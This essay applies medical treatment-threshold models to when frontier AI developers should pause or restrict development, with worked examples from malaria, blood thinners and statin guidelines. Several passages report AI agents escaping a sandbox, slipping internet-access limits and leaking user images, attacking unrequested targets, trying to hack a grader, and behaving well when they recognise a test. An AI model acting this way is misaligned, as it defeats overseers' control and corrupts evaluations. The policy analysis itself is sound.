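# Choosing probability thresholds for pausing or restricting frontier AI development

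## What a risk threshold for AI development would decide

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are called frontier models, and the companies are called frontier developers. Many of the people who build these models think a future one could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given harm over a given period. If the risk exceeds that limit, the developer must change its plans.

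Doctors face a similar decision because they rarely know for certain that a patient has a disease. They treat once the probability of disease passes a threshold, which depends on the harm of treating a healthy person and the harm of failing to treat a sick one. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave a formula for this threshold. Whether AI developers could set their own limits this way is an open question.

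Choosing a risk threshold became a practical question in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. By late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had cited more than two dozen sources on a dispute inside the two companies over whether to release their strongest models, keep them internal, or stop training new ones. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it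 came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a kind of threshold without a number.

### What a developer could pause or restrict

A frontier model goes through training, internal use and release. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large dataset. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Employees then use the model inside the company to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Release can mean a chat product, access for a few vetted customers, or publication of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so any restriction has to come before that step.

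A risk threshold that applied only to release would have stopped neither of two OpenAI incidents, because the models responsible were unreleased. Citing TechCrunch, a Chinese news report (凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*, 2026) says that an agent, a model that acts by itself over many steps, found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access while working on a search task in training. The agent reached a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked. The other incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

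### The decisions a threshold could trigger

The mildest response to a crossed threshold is closer scrutiny. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that crossing one could oblige a company to run extra in-depth tests, perhaps with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might hold a veto. A stronger response is to add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, better security around the model weights, or tighter limits on what an agent can access. Often a safeguard brings the estimated risk back under the threshold, and the original plan goes ahead.

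A restriction goes further by limiting who may use a model, or for what, while development continues. Anthropic has adopted one for its own staff. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

A pause is a temporary stop to training or improving more capable models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. OpenAI has since disclosed that it halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after a series of security incidents. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment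 and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Amodei also calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", which is consistent with the delay because a halt across the whole field is different from one company starting one training run later. The reported reasons for all these stops were incidents and unfinished safety work, and nobody described a probability that had crossed a threshold.

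The decision to resume gets less attention than it deserves. A pause can end on a set date, as Anthropic's does, or when there is enough evidence, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the same threshold governs both stopping and resuming, a company whose risk estimate hovers near it will stop and restart in response to noise. That is a reason to set the threshold for resuming below the one for stopping.

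A single risk scale can also have several thresholds. Koessler and colleagues note that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such thresholds, many industries apply the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, which requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

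### Risk, capability and compute

A risk threshold directly limits the level of danger. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Choosing X and Y is the hard part, because AI developers have few past incidents to study and must rely on modelling and expert judgement, whereas aviation regulators can draw on long records and well-understood types of failure.

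A capability threshold limits what a model can do, as a stand-in for risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can check for that capability directly, but it is an imperfect measure of risk because harm also requires a malicious person with access, skill and materials, and a society unprepared for the attack.

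Compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, are even further removed from risk. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is classed as one that may pose "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. A developer can easily measure compute and forecast it before training begins, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and some large models have only harmless abilities. Compute therefore works best as a first filter to pick out the models that need a closer look.

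A newer candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a shared metric for industry-wide limits, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures the result of training rather than the resources used. Pachocki concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some of the gain from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

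Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company first states how much risk is tolerable. It then builds a risk model, which sets out the steps leading from an AI model's abilities to harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. In an invented example, ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, a certain level of AI help would raise each group's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.05 percent, and the company tolerates an added risk of 0.1 percentage points a year. The added risk across the ten groups is 0.4 points, four times the limit. If safeguards keep the help from nine of the ten groups, the added risk falls to 0.04 points and the company can release the model. Because every figure in this calculation is open to dispute, the researchers say risk thresholds should for now inform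 decisions but not determine them.

They also point to a trade-off. Fixing a limit in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a motive to estimate the risk as low.

### Four things a probability has to specify

If an evaluator reports a 1 percent risk of catastrophe from a new model, the figure is useless for a decision unless the evaluator also says which harm it refers to, over what period, caused by whom, and compared with what. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a good test of whether a threshold is specific enough: several evaluators with access to the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model.

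"Catastrophe" can refer to very different levels of harm. Britain's National Risk Register uses the word for an event that kills more than 1,000 people, and human extinction would kill about eight million times as many. A threshold therefore needs to specify the severity of the harm as well as its probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company's framework for describing severe harm in deaths and dollars without attaching a probability to any specific risk. A threshold's strictness also depends on how many scenarios it covers. US rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast) and now allow 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit is about as strict as the old ones combined, although the number is more than three times as high.

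The period over which risk is measured changes the number just as much. Aviation measures risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider 12 months, which suits a company's planning cycle. But a group that uses a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years, in which case a one-year period would exclude its attack.

Causation is harder to define. Under the "but-for" test that lawyers use, a model causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. On its own, this test counts far too many harms, because a general-purpose technology contributes a little to almost everything. A threshold could therefore count only direct effects, such as an attack by someone who used the model, and exclude the losses of workers whom AI displaces. Someone also has to decide whether a company's risk figure includes harm from a stolen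 copy of its model, or from a rival's model built with the same methods.

A threshold also needs a baseline against which to measure risk. Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, it is usually most useful to measure the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the baseline includes every model already on the market, each new release may look harmless even as the total risk grows. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) calls this "risk creep". For example, ten releases that each add 0.3 percentage points would all pass a limit of 0.5, but together they would add about 3. If the baseline includes what competitors will probably do next, every company can excuse its own recklessness by saying it expects the same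 from the others.

A company deciding whether to pause should compare the risk of going ahead with the risk of stopping. Suppose the risk is 5 percent if it continues and 4 percent if it pauses while its rivals carry on. Pausing then removes one percentage point of risk, and the company should weigh the drawbacks of a pause against that one point, not all five. The rivals may well carry on. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei's September essay by saying that China had no plans to slow down. In a related objection to how people talk about AI risk in general, Amodei argues that it is a mistake to picture AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how developers build the systems. He is right, but a threshold can still be useful if each probability is tied to a particular course of action.

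### Hazard and cumulative probability

Two numbers describe a risk that continues over time. The hazard is the chance that the catastrophe happens in the current month or year, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative probability is the chance that it happens at some point over a longer period. With a constant monthly hazard *h*, the chance of getting through *n* months without the catastrophe is (1 − *h*)^*n*, so the cumulative probability is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

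One proposal sets a ceiling for AI developers of 1 percent risk a month. At that level, the chance of getting through a year safely is 0.99^12, or about 0.886, so the cumulative risk is about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month adds risk only if the earlier months passed safely.

| Hazard per month | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
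| 0.1 percent | 1.2 percent | 5.8 percent | 11 percent |
| 1 percent | 11 percent | 45 percent | 70 percent |
| 3 percent | 31 percent | 84 percent | 97 percent |

These figures assume that the hazard is known and constant. If evaluators think the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent a month, their average is still 1 percent, and the one-year probability falls only slightly, to 10.8 percent. The ten-year probability falls much more, from 70 percent to 46 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the hazard is zero. Each month without an incident is some evidence that it is zero.

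A pause lowers cumulative risk only if it makes later development safer. Two years of development at a risk of 1 percent a month carry a cumulative risk of 21 percent. A six-month pause that changes nothing else postpones those two years but leaves the total at 21 percent. If the company uses the six months to halve the later monthly risk, the total drops to 11 percent, assuming that the pause itself is free of danger. Amodei objected to the 2023 calls for a pause on similar grounds. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time, when the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from current models.

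Fully specifying a probability does not settle where the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators in other industries seem to have copied their limits from one another, yet the limits still differ widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year. Few regulators appear to have derived their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits, which is the starting point for the medical threshold.

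## The Pauker–Kassirer treatment threshold

Pauker and Kassirer published their model in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. It applies to a doctor who has no tests left to order, does not know whether the patient has the disease, and must decide whether to treat. The patient may be sick or healthy, and the doctor may treat or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The doctor assigns each one a utility, a number for how good it is. Utilities can be measured in any unit, such as chance of survival, years of life, or the patient's own rating, as long as all four outcomes use the same one.

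| | Patient is sick | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | U₁ | U₂ |
| Doctor does not treat | U₃ | U₄ |

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out the derivation in *The threshold model revisited*. The benefit B is what treatment gains for a sick patient, U₁ − U₃. The harm H is what treatment costs a healthy one, U₄ − U₂. If the probability of disease is *p*, treating has an expected utility of *p*U₁ + (1 − *p*)U₂, and not treating has an expected utility of *p*U₃ + (1 − *p*)U₄. The difference is *p*B − (1 − *p*)H, which is positive when

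*p* > H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, which depends only on the ratio of B to H. If the two are equal, the doctor should treat when disease is more likely than not. If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10 percent. A doctor who treats patients right at that level will treat nine healthy people for every sick one, which is still the correct policy given those values.

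Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) calculated the threshold for a real case in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, using data from rural Burkina Faso. A nurse in a village dispensary sees a child under five with a fever and has no malaria test. The researchers assumed that the drugs kill 1 patient in 10,000, which is probably too high, since a review of trials with more than 20,000 patients found no death clearly caused by the drugs. Untreated malaria kills an extra 3.7 percent of young children who have it. So H is 0.0001, and B is 0.037 minus 0.0001, because a treated child who has malaria also runs the risk from the drugs. The threshold is 0.0001/0.037, or about 0.3 percent. In older children and adults, who have some immunity, untreated malaria kills an extra 0.14 percent, and the threshold rises to 7.1 percent.

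In the dry season, malaria causes 3.2 percent of fevers in children under five and 1.7 percent in everyone else. The nurse should therefore treat a feverish young child for malaria, even though the child almost certainly has something else, but should not treat a feverish adult for it.

Bisoffi and colleagues then counted the price of the drugs as well as deaths. When they valued a life saved at €3,150, the threshold rose from 0.3 to 1.1 percent for young children and from 7.1 to 52.5 percent for adults. At €525 a life, the drugs were not worth buying for an adult even if malaria was certain. The disease and the drugs were the same in each calculation, and the thresholds changed only because the researchers changed which harms they counted and how much money they valued a life at.

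### A pause as the treatment

To apply the formula to AI, let a pause be the treatment, and let the disease be the statement "this development would end in catastrophe". The catastrophe can be mass casualties, loss of control or extinction, as long as *p* and B refer to the same one. B is then what a pause gains if development would otherwise have ended in catastrophe: the harm averted, minus the cost of pausing. H is what a pause costs if development would have gone well. New medicines arrive later, the company loses revenue, and a less careful rival may take the lead. If B is 99 times H, the company should pause once *p* passes 1 percent. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom casts the roles differently and makes AI itself the risky operation.)

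Putting B and H on one scale is hard, and clinical researchers sometimes do it badly. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, calculated how likely prostate cancer has to be before a biopsy is worthwhile. When the only harm they counted from the surgery that may follow was death, at 0.4 percent, the threshold was close to zero. When they counted erectile dysfunction instead, at 37 percent, the threshold was 21 percent. But they compared that 37 percent directly with a gain in survival of 10 percentage points, which treats a case of erectile dysfunction as equal to a death. An AI company would make the same mistake on a larger scale if it added lost revenue to lost lives without an explicit exchange rate.

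The medical case for maximizing expected utility also relies on decisions being repeated. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from the US Institute of Medicine, doctors cannot always be right, so they should choose the strategy that produces the most good outcomes over a lifetime of decisions. The nurse who treats every feverish child is wrong 97 times in 100 but still saves lives on average. A frontier developer makes far fewer decisions of this kind, and if the catastrophe is extinction, there are no more decisions after the first bad outcome.

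The formula can still be used for a choice made only once. Decision theorists also defend expected utility for such choices, on the ground that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways must choose as if maximizing it. The lack of repetition is a bigger problem for estimating *p*. Researchers got the figure of 3.2 percent by studying feverish children and working out how many of the fevers malaria had caused, but there is no comparable set of AI transitions to study.

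### When the treatment only partly works

A treatment rarely removes all of the danger. The 1975 formula represents a weak treatment as a small B, but for AI it is better to represent the treatment's effectiveness separately, because people who agree about the danger often disagree about whether a pause would help.

Suppose that a pause costs *c* whatever happens, that it cuts the probability of catastrophe by a fraction *r*, and that a catastrophe loses L. If the company continues, its expected loss is *p*L. If it pauses, the expected loss is *c* + (1 − *r*)*p*L. Pausing is better when *rp*L is greater than *c*, which means

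*p* > *c* / (*r*L).

This is the original threshold with B = *r*L − *c* and H = *c*. The table shows the result when the loss from a pause is 1 percent of the loss from a catastrophe.

| Share of the risk that a pause removes (*r*) | Threshold for pausing |
|---|---|
| All of it | 1 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 percent |
| 0.2 | 5 percent |
| 0.1 | 10 percent |
| 0.01 | 100 percent |

The last row means that the company should never pause, however certain it is of catastrophe, because pausing would lose as much as it could save. The same goes for a pause that increases the risk, for example by letting a reckless competitor take the lead.

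For the company that could cut its risk only from 5 to 4 percent by pausing alone, *r* is 0.2. If *c* is 1 percent of L, the threshold is 5 percent, the same as the company's risk. If its rivals agreed to stop too and *r* rose to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 2 percent, and a 5 percent risk would clearly justify pausing. An international agreement can therefore change the right decision even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes.

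Felder and Mayrhofer, in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017), derive both the probability of illness that justifies a treatment with a given chance of success and the chance of success that justifies treatment at a given probability of illness. The second condition, in the terms used here, is that *r* must be greater than *c*/(*p*L). A company that puts the risk at 5 percent and the cost of a pause at 1 percent of L should ask whether the pause would remove more than a fifth of the risk. That question may be easier to argue about than the 5 percent estimate, because the answer depends on what safety researchers would do with the time.

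Doctors use the same rule to decide who should stay on blood thinners. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculated thresholds from a trial of rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, in patients who had already had a clot. On placebo, 7.1 percent had another clot within 6 to 12 months. The drug cut that by 81.2 percent but caused bleeding in 4.8 percent of patients. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9 percent, which is below 7.1 percent, so the average patient in the trial should take the drug. But most patients rate a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3 percent.

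Sinclair, Cook and colleagues, a group that included Pauker, state the rule using the number of patients a doctor would treat to prevent one bad event. The minimum risk that justifies treatment is 1 divided by the product of that number and *r*. This form is useful for checking one's own values. Setting *c* at 1 percent of L means accepting 100 fully effective pauses to prevent one catastrophe. Someone who finds that number absurdly high or low should change *c*/L before arguing about *p*.

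In the blood-thinner case, a clinician can also get the threshold wrong by counting the clots twice. This happens if they treat "having a clot" as the disease and ask how probable it has to be, while also using the 7.1 percent recurrence rate to measure how bad the disease is. The threshold then comes out at an implausible 83 percent. Djulbegovic and colleagues say the classic formula works only if the definition of the disease does not include the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. When the definition does include it, the clinician should apply the threshold to the risk of the outcome itself.

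This error is easy to make with AI. "This development would end in catastrophe" already includes the outcome, so L has to be the full loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the disease is instead "this model has goals its developers did not intend", and such a model causes a catastrophe one time in ten. Then, with *c* at 1 percent of L and *r* at 0.5, the company should pause when the probability of unintended goals passes 20 percent. This is the same policy as pausing at a 2 percent probability of catastrophe. The company would make the error if it compared one team's estimate of the probability of unintended goals with another team's limit on the probability of catastrophe.

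A restriction, the alternative to pausing or doing nothing, has a lower cost than a pause and usually a smaller effect. Suppose that limiting a model to vetted customers costs 0.05 percent of L and removes a tenth of the risk, while a pause costs 1 percent and removes half. The restriction is worthwhile above 0.5 percent. A pause beats doing nothing above 2 percent, but it beats the restriction only above about 2.4 percent, where the extra risk it removes justifies its extra cost. A company with several options therefore needs a series of thresholds, each comparing an option with the next milder one. Comparing a pause only with doing nothing would set its threshold slightly too low.

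### When to run another test

The 1975 model assumes that no more evidence is available. Pauker and Kassirer dropped that assumption in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which uses two thresholds instead of one. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result.

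The reasoning is that a test is only worth running if it could change the decision. How far a result moves the probability depends on the test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) give the formulas for a test that costs nothing in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. If each test has a cost *t*, in the same units as B and H, the formulas become:

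Testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + *t*] / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

Test-treatment threshold = [specificity × H − *t*] / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

Each option's value is its net gain or loss relative to doing nothing. Testing gains B for every sick patient the test catches, loses H for every healthy patient it wrongly flags, and loses *t* for every patient tested. The testing threshold is the probability of disease at which these gains and losses cancel out. The test-treatment threshold is the probability at which testing and immediate treatment have equal value.

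Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to pause a development plan, with B equal to 99 and H equal to 1. Without a test, it should pause if the probability that the plan is dangerous is above 1 percent. It can also run a set of evaluations that flags 80 percent of dangerous plans and clears 90 percent of safe ones. Running the evaluations does 0.05 units of harm, a twentieth as much as a needless pause. The testing threshold is then 0.15/79.3, or about 0.19 percent, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.85/20.7, or about 4.1 percent. The company should continue without testing below 0.19 percent, run the evaluations between the two thresholds, and pause without testing above 4.1 percent.

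Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. At a prior probability of 1 percent, a bad result raises the estimate to 7.5 percent and a good one lowers it to 0.2 percent, so the result determines whether the company pauses. At 5 percent, a good result lowers the estimate only to about 1.2 percent, still above the 1 percent threshold. The company would pause whatever the evaluations showed, so it has no reason to wait for them.

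Under the formula, greater worry justifies more testing before drastic action only up to a point. Beyond that point, a company should pause first, which runs against a common instinct. A company at 5 percent should pause and then test to learn when it can resume.

Better tests widen the range in which testing is worthwhile. If the evaluations caught only half of the dangerous plans, the range would narrow to between 0.3 and 1.7 percent. AI evaluations can be weak because a model may behave well when it recognizes the test. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, the usual way of combining results assumes that the accuracy of one test does not depend on the result of another. But a model that can recognize one evaluation can probably recognize the next, so ten clean results may be only slightly more informative than one.

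In the illustration, evaluations that cost more than about 0.69 would not be worth running at any probability, because pausing would not cost the company much more. Bisoffi and colleagues found such a case in Burkina Faso, where malaria causes 25.1 percent of fevers in adults and older children during the rainy season. When the researchers counted only deaths, the two thresholds for these patients were 3 and 60.9 percent, so the nurse should test. When they also counted money, a test was worth at most €0.64 but cost €0.71.

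For an AI developer, *t* should also include the risk of waiting for the result. A fever patient can wait in the dispensary for a quarter of an hour, but a company that continues training during a three-month evaluation is taking the risk it wanted to measure.

### The thresholds doctors actually use

Doctors' own thresholds are often much higher than the calculated ones. For tuberculosis of the lungs, de Rooij and colleagues put the calculated threshold at around 2 to 3 percent, yet most physicians say they would not treat a patient with a probability of disease below 20 to 50 percent. The doctors knew roughly how dangerous the disease and the drugs were, but differed from the calculation in how they combined those facts into a threshold. One likely reason is that they gave more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to a death they had failed to prevent. In a Rwandan study,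 adding regret and cost to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent.

Regret here means the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome of the choice that was right in hindsight. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) uses regret to find a doctor's personal threshold. The doctor rates, from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret they could feel), how much they would regret failing to give a treatment that the patient turned out to need, and how much they would regret giving one that the patient turned out not to need. The first rating replaces B and the second replaces H. A doctor who answers 60 and 30 thinks a missed treatment is twice as bad as a needless one, and so has a threshold of 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent.

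Another model mixes intuition with calculation. Psychologists who hold dual-processing theories distinguish fast, emotional thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), with Pauker as a co-author, built a threshold on this idea in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*. They multiply the calculated threshold by

1 + [γ / 2(1 − γ)] × (H_i / H) × (1 − B_i / H_i),

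where B_i and H_i are the benefit and harm as the doctor feels them, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of intuition. When γ is 0, the doctor follows the calculation. Suppose the calculated threshold is 10 percent, γ is 0.5, and the harm feels as large as it really is. If the benefit feels twice as large as the harm, the threshold drops to 5 percent. If it feels half as large, the threshold rises to 12.5 percent. This could explain why some doctors treat too much and others too little after reading the same evidence.

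Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) compared the three thresholds in *How do physicians decide to treat*. Forty-one people answered their online survey, which went to physicians in Florida and members of an evidence-based medicine discussion group. Two were not practising physicians, but excluding them made no significant difference. Each participant read six short case descriptions, or vignettes. Three were about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, which almost all participants had treated. The other three were about acute myeloid leukaemia, which only 16 had treated.

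For each disease, the researchers wrote a base case, one in which treatment had a better ratio of benefit to harm (and so a lower threshold), and one in which the ratio was worse. They held the probability of embolism at 50 percent throughout and described the risk of a leukaemia relapse in words. They randomised the order of the cases and collected regret ratings on the two scales. In the base cases, they told the physicians the calculated threshold above which treatment was justified.

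The table shows how many of the 41 chose to treat, and how many made the choice that each model predicted.

| Vignette | Chose to treat | Fit expected utility | Fit regret | Fit dual-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, low threshold | 41 | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| Embolism, base case | 40 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Embolism, high threshold | 16 | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| Leukaemia, low threshold | 36 | 36 | 23 | 33 |
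| Leukaemia, base case | 27 | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| Leukaemia, high threshold | 8 | 8 | 25 | 40 |

The physicians treated less often as the threshold rose, as the basic idea predicts. The dual-processing threshold matched 85 percent of the 246 decisions, the regret threshold 76 percent and the expected-utility threshold 68 percent. The odds that a decision matched the dual-processing model were 2.61 times the odds for expected utility (95 percent confidence interval 1.67 to 4.08) and 1.75 times the odds for regret (1.11 to 2.77). The paper prints these two ratios the wrong way round, as the confidence intervals show. The regret threshold did only marginally better than the expected-utility threshold.

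The expected-utility column is identical to the column of physicians who treated, so the calculated answer must have been "treat" in all six vignettes, including the two in which most physicians refused. The physicians responded to the balance of benefit and harm but did not use the Pauker–Kassirer formula, even though 29 of the 41 said they understood decision analysis.

I would not read too much into which threshold won, because the regret and dual-processing thresholds used each physician's own ratings, while the expected-utility threshold was the same for everyone and so had less chance of fitting individual choices. The sample was also small, and the decisions did not affect real patients. The more useful finding for AI is that telling physicians the calculated threshold did not get them to follow it. A company that publishes a threshold but lets its executives decide at the time whether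 to act on it should expect something similar.

### Regret with nobody left to feel it

Regret is an appealing basis for decisions about AI because most people can say which mistake they would regret more, though few can put a utility on the end of civilization. One limitation is that nobody would be alive to regret a mistake that caused extinction.

Regret, in the literal sense of a feeling people have afterwards, is no guide to the worst case. If a company fails to pause and everyone dies, nobody is left to feel regret, so B is zero. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 0), or 100 percent, which implies that the company should never pause. A terrible disaster with survivors would therefore justify more caution than extinction, which cannot be right.

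One reply is that only anticipated regret matters. The 2014 experiment by Djulbegovic and colleagues used regret in this sense, because most medical decisions are irreversible and regret is only useful if it is felt beforehand. An executive can dread extinction today, but this is dread of the loss itself, since no one would be alive to feel regret afterward. Regret then means only how bad the outcome is, and the formula reduces to ordinary utilities. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* (Fujii and Osaki, 2018) makes this point mathematically by showing that if regret grows in proportion to the loss, the threshold is the same as under expected utility.

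Regret changes the treatment threshold only if it grows faster or slower than the loss. Fujii and Osaki think it grows faster, because that would explain some choices that expected utility cannot, such as buying both insurance and lottery tickets. In their numerical example, regret grows with the cube of the loss, and a treatment has a benefit of 0.45 and a harm of 0.2. Expected utility gives a threshold of 31 percent. Adding regret with a weight of 3 lowers it to about 20 percent.

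The effect is far larger when B and H are very unequal. If B is 99 times H, someone who cared only about this cubic regret would pause at a risk of about one in a million, whereas expected utility gives a threshold of one in a hundred. Yet in the Rwandan tuberculosis study, regret and cost together raised the threshold. People could therefore cite regret to justify almost any threshold for pausing AI, depending on which mistake they would regret more and how steeply that regret grows with the size of the loss.

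The two rating scales also pose a problem because they stop at 100. Someone who gives extinction the maximum and a needless pause a 20 has a threshold of 17 percent. Even the lowest nonzero whole-number rating for a needless pause, 1, gives a threshold of about 1 percent. Someone who gives 100 to a disaster that kills a million people also has no way to rate extinction as worse. The cap matters little for a doctor comparing a missed cancer with an unneeded biopsy, but for extinction it could determine the threshold.

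Tsalatsanis and colleagues also use the idea of acceptable regret, the share of a treatment's benefit that a doctor would tolerate losing through a wrong decision. A doctor who could accept missing one necessary biopsy in 20 would be comfortable withholding biopsies when the probability of cancer is below 5 percent. Most people would presumably not accept losing any share of humanity's survival, so the company could not comfortably continue at any probability of catastrophe above zero. Some AI researchers may feel this way, but acceptable regret cannot tell them when to stop, because the result is the same at every probability above zero.

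Hindsight is also a poor guide after a pause. If a company pauses and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the pause prevented one or was a waste. Because only the losses from pausing are visible, the people who ordered the pause may come to regret it even if it prevented a catastrophe. Executives who anticipate that regret will set their threshold too high.

Regret ratings could still help with smaller catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a month. There would be survivors, an investigation could often establish whether a pause would have helped, and the harm is similar enough to familiar disasters that people could rate it sensibly. For extinction, a company has to state L and *c* directly and defend them.

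## How guideline thresholds for statins and anticoagulants moved

Statins are pills that lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors recommend them to almost everyone who has already had a heart attack. For people who feel well, the decision depends on how likely they are to have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. A doctor enters the patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits into a risk equation and compares the result with a cut-off chosen by a panel of experts.

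The equation gives the probability of the bad outcome itself, so the treatment threshold takes the form *c*/(*r*L). The threshold should fall when a drug is cheaper or safer (a smaller *c*) or more effective (a larger *r*). Guideline thresholds have fallen a long way since 2000, but not always for these reasons.

| Year | Country | 10-year risk at which doctors offer a statin | Outcome counted | Risk equation |
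|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Britain | Above 30 percent | Coronary heart disease | Framingham |
| 2001 | US | 10 percent, if LDL cholesterol is at least 130 mg/dL | Heart attack or coronary death | Framingham |
| 2006 | Britain | 20 percent | Cardiovascular disease | Any suitable one |
| 2013 | US | 7.5 percent (optional from 5) | Heart attack, stroke, or death from either disease | Pooled cohort equations |
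| 2014 | Britain | 10 percent | Cardiovascular disease | QRISK2 |
| 2018 | US | 7.5 percent (optional from 5) | Same as 2013 | Pooled cohort equations |
| 2023 | Britain | 10 percent (lower if the patient wants it) | Cardiovascular disease | QRISK3 |
| 2026 | US | 5 percent (optional from 3) | Fatal or non-fatal heart attack or stroke | PREVENT |

### Britain: cheaper pills and a wider outcome

In 2000, Britain's National Service Framework for coronary heart disease offered statins to healthy people only if their 10-year risk of the disease was above 30 percent. People with a risk of 15 to 30 percent could not get statins on prescription from the National Health Service, but from 2004, according to Diabetes on the Net, they could buy one statin, simvastatin, without a prescription.

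In 2006 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their price, lowered the cut-off for statins from a 30 percent risk of coronary disease to a 20 percent risk of any cardiovascular disease, including strokes. INAHTA's *Statins for the prevention of cardiovascular events* reproduces the guidance. A 30 percent risk of coronary disease corresponds to a cardiovascular risk of about 40 percent, so the new cut-off was about half the old one.

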